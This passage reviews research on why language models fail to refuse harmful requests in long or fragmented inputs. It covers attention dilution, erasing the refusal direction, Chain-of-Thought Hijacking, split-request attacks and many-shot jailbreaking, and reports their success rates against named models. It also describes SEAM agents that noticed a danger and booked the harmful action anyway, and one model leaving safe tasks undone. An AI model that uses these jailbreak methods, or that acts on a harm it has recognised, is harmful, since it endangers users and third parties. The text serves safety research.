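A model can also run short of attention, steps before the answer, and space in its internal representations. Attention is limited because the weights that a token gives to the context always add up to one. Steps are limited when a model must answer immediately, because it has only one pass through its layers to decode a string, detect a harmful instruction and choose a first word. A model that reasons first can spread this work over many tokens. Space is limited because the model represents each token as a fixed-length list of numbers, where information about the puzzle, the answer format and the danger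 of the request may interfere. Attention is the easiest of the three to measure, and most of the later work concentrates on it.

### How attention divides

Each layer has several attention mechanisms, known as heads, working side by side. Each head scores the tokens in the context for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

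Here sᵢ is the score of token i, αᵢ is its weight, n is the number of tokens, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. Every token, however irrelevant, adds to the sum in the denominator and so slightly reduces the weight of the others.

Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long and an attention head gives each of them a score of 3, while each token of harmless filler scores 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the request adds about 402 to the softmax sum and each filler token adds 1. With 1,000 filler tokens, the request gets 402/1,402 of the attention, or about 29%. With 47,000, it gets 402/47,402, or about 0.8%.

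A head that scores the request more highly can offset this. The table shows the request's share of attention at three different scores.

| Score of each request token | 1,000 filler tokens | 10,000 filler tokens | 47,000 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 89% | 45% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Because the formula uses exponentials, a score increase of only about 3.9 offsets a 47-fold increase in filler. Real attention heads can produce differences that large, so only measurement can show whether filler dilutes harmful requests.

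*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured attention in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers attached a string of 60 tokens to each of 100 harmful requests and tuned it over 2,000 steps until it worked as a jailbreak. For each attention head, they compared the attention on the request with and without the string. On Gemma 2 9B, the median head kept about 80% of its attention on the request when the untuned string was attached, and about 30% after the string was tuned.

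The string stayed the same length throughout, so its length can explain at most the first loss. The rest came from its content, which drew attention away by getting higher scores. This supports the idea that other text competes with the request, but 60 tokens of gibberish are not a long or demanding input.

### The refusal direction

To test whether the loss of attention weakens refusal, researchers need to measure refusal inside the model. They usually use a method from Arditi and colleagues. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activation, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged each group's activations at the tokens just after the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction from "harmless"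 to "harmful". They repeated this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the direction that best controlled refusals on separate examples.

They then tested whether the direction affects what the model does. Erasing it from the activations made models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Both effects appeared in all 13 open models they tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction barely changed most scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the models hadn't become worse at everything.

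The refusal component measures how strongly the direction is present in an activation:

R = ⟨h, v⟩

In this formula, h is the activation and v is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. The angle brackets mean that we multiply the matching numbers in h and v and add up the results. R is the projection of h onto v. If v pointed due north, R would be how far north h lies, regardless of how far east or west it is.

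Arditi and colleagues used a similar measure to study a tuned string like the one in *Attention Slipping*. They tested Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests and found that attaching the string lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. In the eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal, attention shifted from the request to the tuned string. The test involved one string and one very small model, but it links the two halves of the argument because the refusal signal fell when attention shifted.

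Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that it may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) combined these ideas into the most developed version of the view. They studied reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer, and argued that harmless reasoning can weaken refusal just as harmless input can. They called this effect refusal dilution. In their account, tokens that express harmful intent strengthen the refusal signal and harmless tokens weaken it, so enough harmless reasoning lowers the signal below the level needed for refusal.

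They began with a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests. When they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, the model complied with 27% of the requests. It complied with 51% when it reasoned at its usual length, and with 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

The trend is large, but the pilot doesn't cleanly test dilution. The long condition changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning, and encouraging a model to reason step by step may itself make it more compliant. The pilot also didn't fill the extra reasoning with an unrelated puzzle. If the model spent that reasoning on the harmful request, the proportion of harmful tokens didn't fall.

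In the main attack, a second language model writes a difficult logic puzzle and adds the harmful request at the end. The second model then revises the prompt based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, aiming for longer reasoning and a harmful answer. The target sometimes worked on the puzzle for more than five minutes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set, alongside the best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

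| Model | Best earlier attack | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 99 |
| ChatGPT o4 Mini | 65 | 94 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66 | 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22 | 94 |

The attack also succeeded every time on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. These rates were very high for 2025, especially for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had resisted the other attacks well. Developers have since replaced the four commercial models in the table.

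The rates show that the attack worked, not that it worked by dilution. The attacking model does more than add a puzzle. It also translates the harmful goal into the puzzle's abstract terms and asks for it as a practical example of the solution, which is a disguise in its own right. It gets several tries, too. The comparison has no version with the same disguise and a puzzle that takes ten seconds, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much the five minutes contributed. (A small test that varied GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort found no steady relationship with success.)

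### The evidence from inside Qwen3-14B

Zhao and colleagues couldn't inspect the internals of the commercial models, so they looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They first confirmed that the model has a refusal direction. Erasing the direction raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

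Next they measured how the refusal component, R, changes as reasoning grows. They put the same puzzle before harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests in a simple role-play wrapper, and let the model produce up to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle. They cut pieces out of the middle of this reasoning to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens, and measured R at the last token of each. R fell as the reasoning got longer for both kinds of harmful request, mostly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker form of this pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

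This is the best evidence for refusal dilution. The puzzle was the same every time, and the reasoning ended the same way because the cuts came from the middle, so the difference in results must come from that middle part. The harmful requests were also plainer than in the attack on commercial models, which makes disguise a less likely cause. However, this means the measurements don't come from the kind of prompt that achieved the 94% to 100% success rates.

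A bigger problem is that Zhao and colleagues measured R at the last token of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had written its reasoning about the request. A low value there may just reflect the model's work on the puzzle, and R could have recovered when the model turned to the request. To show that dilution causes compliance, they would need to track R up to the first word of the answer and check whether the model refuses less often as R falls.

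They also measured the ratio of each attention head's attention on the harmful request to its attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158. The change is modest, and these lengths span less than a tenth of the range over which they measured R.

The ratio also can't detect dilution of the kind in the worked example. In the softmax formula, the request's share of attention and the puzzle's share have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other. If extra reasoning only added filler, the ratio within each head would stay exactly the same. A falling ratio means that the scores changed and the model attended more to the puzzle, relative to the request. That shift makes sense for a model that is solving a puzzle, but the quantity of text alone didn't cause it.

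Zhao and colleagues also mapped attention in ten successful jailbreaks. At the first words of the harmful answers, most attention went to the puzzle reasoning and little to the request. But a short request in a very long context would probably get little attention even when the model refused, and the ten maps include no refusals for comparison.

Finally, they tried to show that particular heads cause the effect. They picked 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Switching off six of these lowered R more than switching off six random heads, so these heads help produce the refusal signal. Heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than deeper ones.

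This result doesn't show that these heads' loss of attention weakens refusal in a long trace. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on R, not on whether the model complied. Random heads are also a weak comparison, because many may have nothing to do with the request. A stricter comparison would use heads that attend to the request just as much but don't lose that attention as the reasoning gets longer.

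The most direct test would be to leave the 47,000 tokens in place and restore the attention. If refusals came back, the lost attention would be the cause. Hu and colleagues came close to this test with a defence that exaggerates the differences between attention scores. It reduced the success of several other jailbreaks while leaving performance on ordinary tasks largely intact. But they point out that the defence might work either by returning attention to the harmful request or by concentrating it on the surrounding text, so that the model loses track of the request and writes something useless.

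### Does refusal fade or drop suddenly?

Other reasoning models show a different pattern. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at each point in the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the refusal score for harmful requests rose and then stayed about as high as in well-protected models. It fell sharply only in the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning and begins the answer.

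Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching these heads off cut the attack success rate to below 10% in poorly protected models. In Zhao and colleagues' account, the heads that support refusal gradually attend less to the request. In Yin and colleagues' account, the refusal signal lasts through the reasoning until other heads suppress it at the end. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop in this signal smaller and refusals more common, so length seems to matter in both accounts.

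The two results are compatible because the inputs differed. Yin and colleagues' models reasoned about the harmful request itself, while Qwen3-14B reasoned about a puzzle. It is also unclear exactly what Yin and colleagues' classifier detects. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning could mean that the model had identified the request as harmful, not that it was about to refuse.

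A later study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), compared activations in four open models when reasoning ended in refusal and when it ended in compliance. The two groups were easy to tell apart at the start, hard to tell apart through most of the reasoning, and distinct again at the end. A signal can therefore look weak halfway through and still recover, which makes measurements from the middle of a trace seem less informative. The study used ordinary test requests without long puzzles and compared whole activations rather than R, so it doesn't show that the signal in Qwen3-14B would recover, but Zhao and colleagues' measurements don't rule it out.

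The refusal direction may also miss part of what makes a reasoning model refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and pushed the model's activations away from refusal. Under this push, the model complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning was kept, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning. When they pasted that new reasoning into the model without the push, it still complied with 48%. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the written reasoning. The model could still refuse when R is low if its reasoning has judged the request unacceptable, or comply when R is high if its reasoning has treated the request as the last step of a puzzle.

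*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each, so there is more than one direction to measure. This may not matter much for R in practice, because pushing a model along any of these directions had a similar effect, with fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests.

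A more serious possibility is that harm and refusal have separate signals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens just after it. In that work, some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If long reasoning does the same, R could fall both in a model that no longer represents the request and in one that still represents it as harmful but no longer acts on that.

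## The view that models work out a hidden request but fail to judge it

According to the third explanation, the model finds and understands the request, but its safety judgement responds to stated harm, not to harm it has to infer. In the detective novel example, the model refuses when the reader asks for the murderer's name. When the reader scatters the question across several notes, the model works out what the reader wants and provides it, because none of the notes contains the kind of sentence it learned to refuse.

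*You Know What I'm Saying* (2024) presented an early version of this idea. It described an attack that breaks a harmful goal into nested harmless ones and only hints at the harmful part. Larger models, which are better at picking up hints from context, were more vulnerable. That would be odd if the attack worked by confusing them. Fu and colleagues (first posted February 2026) tested the idea more directly by comparing harmful requests stated outright with the same requests left for the model to infer.

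### Splitting a request

Fu and colleagues took the first 100 requests in AdvBench and had a Gemini 2.0 model break each one up in three ways. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to make yoghurt.

| Condition | Pieces | What the text would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 | The question itself, in full |
| Two parts | 2 | One piece lists milk and a live culture. The other describes warming, stirring and waiting overnight. |
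| Chain | 3 | The first piece heats the milk, the second cools "the heated milk" and adds the culture, and the third keeps "the mixture" warm until it sets. |
| Deduction | 4 | One piece describes milk that has to thicken and turn sour, and another describes bacteria that make acid. The model must work out that the method is fermentation, which no piece names. The last two pieces give a source of bacteria and a temperature. |

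They either used the pieces alone or placed them at random points in unrelated books, making inputs of about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. In a neutral closing message, the same for every split, they asked the model to put the pieces together. The 100 requests, four conditions and three lengths gave 1,200 cases, which they sent to 15 models.

The Gemini model that had split the requests also scored each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning the answer fully complied with the harmful request, counted as unsafe, so the safety ratio includes partly harmful answers and answers that miss the point as safe. Two other judges agreed with the first on about 96% of a sample of answers, so the choice of judge probably matters little.

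A separate model also checked the 300 splits. It found that no single piece contained a whole request, and that in 295 splits the pieces together implied the original request. But in 161 splits, at least one piece contained some sign of danger, so the target model had a hint of the harm before it combined the pieces.

### Stated and inferred requests

When the request was explicit, the average safety ratio across the 15 models was 100% with no surrounding text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. When the models had to infer the request, the ratio was 55%, 43% and 42%.

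Most of that drop came from splitting the request, before any filler was added. Two pieces were enough to bring the average down to 60%, and four pieces that required deduction brought it to 52%. It evidently matters much more whether the request is stated than how hard it is to infer. (The three split conditions also differ in the number of pieces and in how openly the pieces refer to one another, so the small differences between them don't isolate difficulty.)

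The gap also appears beyond these 100 requests. When Fu and colleagues ran three open models on all 520 AdvBench requests, the average safety ratio at 64,000 tokens was 97% for explicit requests and 47% for inferred ones. On HarmBench, the two GPT-oss models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Having a different model write the pieces changed GPT-oss-20b's results by about three points on average. The type of harm made more difference. Across all models and lengths, the safety ratio for inferred requests was 33% for computer crime and 62% for harassment.

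The models varied enormously. The table gives safety ratios in per cent for some of them, with the three split conditions averaged together.

| Model | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
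| GPT-oss-20b | 99 | 89 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-5.2 did best at 64,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash did worst. Gemini 3 Flash was also the only model that often fulfilled explicit requests in long text, so its failures are not limited to cases where the harm must be inferred.

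Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer as the text got longer. They may have refused more often, or they may have combined the pieces less well and given muddled answers, which also count as safe. Fu and colleagues didn't test how well either model combined harmless pieces, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Skill at reasoning didn't predict safety. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in mathematics on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but it fulfilled most of the inferred requests. GPT-oss-20b scored second-lowest but was among the safest when there was no filler. Companies train their models for safety in different ways, which could hide a benefit from better reasoning, but the comparison still shows that a strong reasoner can be very unsafe. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, which don't write a reasoning trace, had a large gap too.

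### The control with harmless requests

If the view is right, models should be good at reconstructing a request from its pieces. To test this, Fu and colleagues split harmless requests on similar subjects in the same three ways and hid them in the same amounts of text. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed the harmless requests 95% to 100% of the time. But its safety ratio on harmful requests in the deduction condition fell from 86% with no filler to 40% at 64,000 tokens.

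GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash also reconstructed 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, though Gemini 3 Flash's safety ratio at 64,000 tokens was 2% in two of the three split conditions. The two models' accuracies are all either 95% or 100%, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 requests. Even with so few requests, the contrast with the safety ratios is too large to be chance.

This control rules out the explanation that the models answered because the scattered pieces confused them. It also counts against a general shortage of capacity, because performance on harmless tasks barely dropped when the models had to combine the same amount of text in the same way.

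But it leaves open a narrower kind of overload. When a request is harmful, the model has to judge it as well as combine the pieces, which is all a harmless request requires. Combining the pieces could interfere with judging the request even if the model always combines them correctly. Fu and colleagues themselves suggest something like this for GPT-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning effort, where working out the request may have used up most of the reasoning the model would otherwise have spent judging it.

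The control also can't show what happened in each harmful case. The pieces contain parts of the answer as well as parts of the request. In the yoghurt example, a model could merge a list of ingredients and a list of steps into a recipe without considering what the user was trying to make. Success on harmless requests shows that the model can merge the pieces, but not that it understands their purpose.

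This also affects the main comparison, because the model has to supply the dangerous knowledge in the explicit condition, whereas the attacker has already supplied much of it in the split conditions. A model might be more willing to organise information the user already has than to produce it from nothing, which could explain some of the gap. Giving models the same pieces along with a plain statement of their purpose would separate the two effects. If models then refused, the missing statement would be the cause of their compliance in the split conditions. The attack is also somewhat less worrying in practice because anyone who can write the pieces already knows part of the answer.

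In the control, GPT-oss-20b found an explicitly stated harmless request only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. If it overlooked harmful requests as often, its 99% safety ratio in the explicit condition includes some requests that it never noticed, and the gap at that length is partly an artefact. Without filler, a request was hard to overlook, and the gap for this model was only 11 points.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

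"Failing to judge" could mean that a model never identifies the harm, or that it identifies the harm and helps anyway. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) separated these failures by dividing reasoning traces into stages for identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. DeepSeek-R1 had identified the risk before giving 93.7% of its unsafe answers to prompts from WildJailbreak. Those prompts are ordinary jailbreaks, so the figure may not apply to scattered requests.

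Fu and colleagues' traces point more towards models not noticing the harm, at least when they reason briefly. In one example, GPT-oss-20b at low effort goes straight to planning the answer and writes nothing about harm. In a progress report on SoS-VO, a website for security research, the team says that longer reasoning moves models from failing to recognise harmful intent towards refusing. The team calls this an "activation gap", meaning that the model can judge the request but doesn't do so by default. In support of this, GPT-4.1's average safety ratio rose from 20% to 76% when the team added an instruction to consider whether the combined information was harmful.

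None of this shows what a model would say if asked about a particular harmful case. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did ask in *SEAM*, using newer models and a different kind of task. They had AI agents operate a computer to run ordinary errands, such as booking a spa session for a client. One page records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the session as being in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page is alarming alone, so the agent likewise has to combine separate facts to see the danger, although this isn't a jailbreak because the user means no harm.

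The test has 600 such scenarios. General-purpose models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs with reasoning off, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it on. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, the rate across all of them was 1.1% to 22.0%. The models also completed more than 90% of matching tasks in which the action was safe, such as a session in cooler water, so the results don't just reflect poor ability at the tasks.

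Zhou and colleagues then showed models the pages from each task and asked whether the booking should go ahead. With reasoning on, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and in 9% to 15% of the safe ones. As agents, they had carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, yet they gave the right answer in more than 80% of those cases when asked. In at least 81% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model clearly recognised the harm, writing the conflict into its reasoning, and then confirmed the booking anyway.

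With reasoning off, the models gave less reliable answers when asked, and one DeepSeek model mentioned the crucial fact before acting in barely 1% of its harmful runs. So both failures occur, and how much a model reasons seems to affect which one is more common.

Other results in *SEAM* fit the view less well. The effect of even an explicit warning depended heavily on where it appeared. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out the harmful action 58% of the time when a sentence in an email on the screen stated the danger, and 8% of the time when the same sentence was in the user's instruction. The contrast between stated and inferred harm can't explain that difference, because the harm was stated both times.

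The problem also extended beyond safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the health limits with spending limits, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the spending limits more than 90% of the time if they appeared only on screen. With reasoning on, stating the limit in the instruction helped about as much for budgets as for safety, though the estimate is imprecise. Missing harm looks like one example of a general weakness in applying scattered facts.

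The newest commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful actions, and GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort carried out 3.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 also left about a fifth of the safe tasks undone, so some of its safety came from doing fewer tasks of any kind.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found a weaker link between understanding and refusal in assistants that process images as well as text. Across the models, the assistants refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not. In one case, a Gemini model correctly identified a plan to record someone secretly and the harm to that person's privacy, but still suggested places to hide the camera. Some models also refused without understanding why a request was harmful. Understanding therefore makes refusal more likely, which a strict version of the view would not predict, but it is far from a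 guarantee.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could behave this way if it has separate signals for harm and refusal and a jailbreak suppresses only the refusal signal, as in the earlier work that *Minionese* describes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives causal evidence that the two signals have different effects. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

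*HARC* (2026) examined the same separation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In certain layers the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, so an input can strongly activate one and barely affect the other. In Llama, they differ most in the late layers. *HARC* suggests that some successful jailbreaks exploit this separation by pushing the model into a state where refusal is weak, whether or not the harm signal is present.

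These findings show that a model can recognise harm internally without refusing, but they do not show that this happens with scattered requests. Testing this would require measuring both signals in an open model as it combines the pieces. If the harmfulness signal rose once the request became clear and the refusal signal stayed low, the model would be recognising the harm but not refusing. If neither rose, it would be combining the pieces without recognising the harm.

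### How this view differs from the other two

In the third explanation, the model fails after it has understood the request, whereas the first two attribute the failure to interference from other text or to a fault in or before the model's recognition that the request is harmful. If the third explanation is right, better reading won't be enough to make a model safe. A model that found and correctly connected every fragment of a request hidden in a long document would be better at completing the attack, unless its developer also trained it to judge what it had inferred.

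The results with no filler are the strongest evidence for the third view over refusal dilution. Splitting the request lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety ratio from 100% to 35%, even though a few sentences can hardly cause dilution. An explicit request in 64,000 tokens of filler usually failed as a jailbreak, although dilution should be severe at that length.

The two GPT-oss models fit this argument badly. With no filler, they lost only about 10 points when the request was split, then another 40 or 50 as the text grew to 64,000 tokens. When Fu and colleagues placed the pieces side by side in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's average safety ratio rose from 68% to 86%, although the model still had to combine them. GPT-oss-20b's ratio barely changed. For GPT-oss-120b, at least, the distance between pieces seems to interfere with judging the request, even though it hardly affects the model's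 ability to combine harmless pieces.

*SEAM* has a similar result. Zhou and colleagues asked agents at the final confirmation page whether to go ahead. The agents said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the website record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it earlier in an email. A model can evidently understand a danger at one point and give it little weight later, which is close to the second view.

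Mismatched generalisation is harder to separate from the third view, because a request split into pieces is itself an unfamiliar kind of input. If safety training consists mostly of requests stated in one place, a model may never have learned to refuse requests presented in any other way. The third view would then be a special case of the first, in which the input is unfamiliar because the request isn't stated outright rather than because the style is odd.

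The two explanations still imply different results from training. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse explicit requests in verse, ciphers and academic prose. If unfamiliar style were the whole problem, the model would already find it easy to refuse a harmful request scattered across plainly worded fragments. If the model has learned to judge only what someone states, this training would do little to help it refuse such requests, and the developer would need examples in which the model has to infer the harm and then refuse.

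## Does length alone make models less safe?

If harmless text dilutes the refusal signal, adding enough of it should make a model less safe, regardless of the text's content. The other two explanations predict that length alone has little effect, unless safety training didn't cover long prompts. A model doesn't have to infer the meaning of a plainly worded request, so even two hundred pages of irrelevant text around it shouldn't matter much. Fu and colleagues found roughly this when they tested 15 models, which mostly still refused explicit requests placed in 64,000 tokens of text. But other researchers have got harmful answers by adding only harmless or meaningless text to a prompt. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what else the prompts contained and where the request was placed.

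### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking is the long-input attack with the best-developed theory. The attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. In the detective novel example, the reader would paste in a few hundred exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels, then ask how this one ends.

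Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the attack mainly on Claude 2.0 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. The attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On a questionnaire about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B give the malign answers.

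Anil and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their main evidence is that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly examples make it likelier, and K is a floor that more examples can't get below. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with intercept log C and slope −α. Log-probabilities let researchers see an attack getting stronger long before it produces a harmful answer.

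Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one example, the negative log-probability is 8, so P is about 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-probability, so P reaches 14% with 16 examples, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 1,024 examples to reach 61%.

The law therefore predicts that a defence which raises C only increases the number of examples the attack needs, whereas one that reduces α to zero would stop it. In the experiments, both ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples raised C but left α about the same. Anil and colleagues also tried adding a second jailbreak to each example. One that exploited competing objectives raised the probability of a harmful answer at every length tested, while a tuned string of tokens had mixed effects.

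Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed power laws of the same form, which supports the idea that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) points out that this is expected if the attack relies on in-context learning, because larger models tend to be better at it.

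However, the law is based on the number of examples, not tokens, and in these experiments both increased together. A test with mismatched topics helps separate their effects. When the final request involved deception, examples from only the "discrimination" category didn't work, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Both prompts were long and full of harmful exchanges, so length can't have been enough, and the examples also had to be varied enough for the model to generalise from them.

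### When the examples are harmless

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) got results in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that in-context learning doesn't easily explain. They tested 50 harmful requests on six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the most that these models accept. They put the request at the end of each prompt and filled the rest with harmful exchanges, harmless ones, one exchange repeated many times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or lorem ipsum (mock-Latin placeholder text).

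The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, with approximate prompt lengths in tokens.

| Filler | None | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 3 | 49 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 85 |
| Harmless exchanges | 3 | 90 | 90 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| Mock-Latin exchanges | 3 | 25 | 61 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

Attack success peaked early, fell almost to nothing, and rebounded at the limit of the model's context window, rather than rising steadily as it would under a power law. Over much of the range, harmless and even meaningless exchanges worked better than harmful ones.

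Kim and colleagues suggest that the exchanges teach the model a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. Another possible explanation is that Meta, Llama 3.1's developer, had trained it to resist many-shot jailbreaking. When Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version before instruction tuning, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. That looks like mismatched generalisation, because the model resisted the kind of long prompt Meta had anticipated but not a similar one.

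Kim and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that context length is the main factor. With harmful exchanges as filler, four of the six models gave fewer harmful answers at 128,000 tokens than with no filler at all. Qwen2.5 14B's rate, for instance, fell from 36% to 14%. Safety collapsed at that length only in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The kind of filler also made a large difference at the same length. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 95% of the time after continuous mock Latin and 15% of the time after the essays. At 8,000 tokens, the rates were 56% after mock Latin and 91% after the essays. The number of examples mattered too. With about 8,000 tokens of harmful exchanges, the same model's rate was 6% for eight long examples, 2% for 32 medium ones and 68% for 128 short ones. Length had its clearest effect only at the limit, where the model's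 rate stayed between 80% and 88% whether the prompt held 128, 512 or 2,048 examples.

### The hostile instruction

Every run in the table also began with an instruction falsely stating that the model's safety rules were suspended. Such an instruction is itself a weak jailbreak against this model, which gave harmful answers 3% of the time when the instruction was used without the filler. The filler may have made the instruction more effective without being able to jailbreak the model by itself.

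Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot. With harmful exchanges as filler, no model then exceeded 10% at any length up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B jumped to 92% and Llama 3.1 70B to 78%, while Qwen2.5 14B reached 22% and the other three stayed below 5%. (The starting rates were near zero by design, because Kim and colleagues had kept only requests that models refused under this instruction.)

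They didn't report results for the ordinary instruction with harmless or meaningless filler. Their most surprising finding, that meaningless text can jailbreak a model, therefore applies only to prompts that also included an instruction to ignore the model's rules. By the definition used here, those prompts weren't pure information-overload attacks.

The way answers were judged adds some doubt about the rebound. GPT-4o decided whether each answer was harmful, and it was instructed to look mainly at whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. A model that agreed and then wrote something useless could count as jailbroken, and useless answers are most likely near a model's context limit.

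Some models do seem to become less safe near their maximum input length. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which users asked for ordinary work, such as writing on a topic, based on harmful material that they supplied. Making the material longer while barely changing its meaning led to many more harmful responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 as the input approached their maximum length. It slightly reduced harmful responses from Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Some of these models were confused and asked the user to stop repeating the material, but they hadn't become more cautious. All of the models tested are old, and newer ones accept far longer inputs.

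### Do harmless examples help or hurt?

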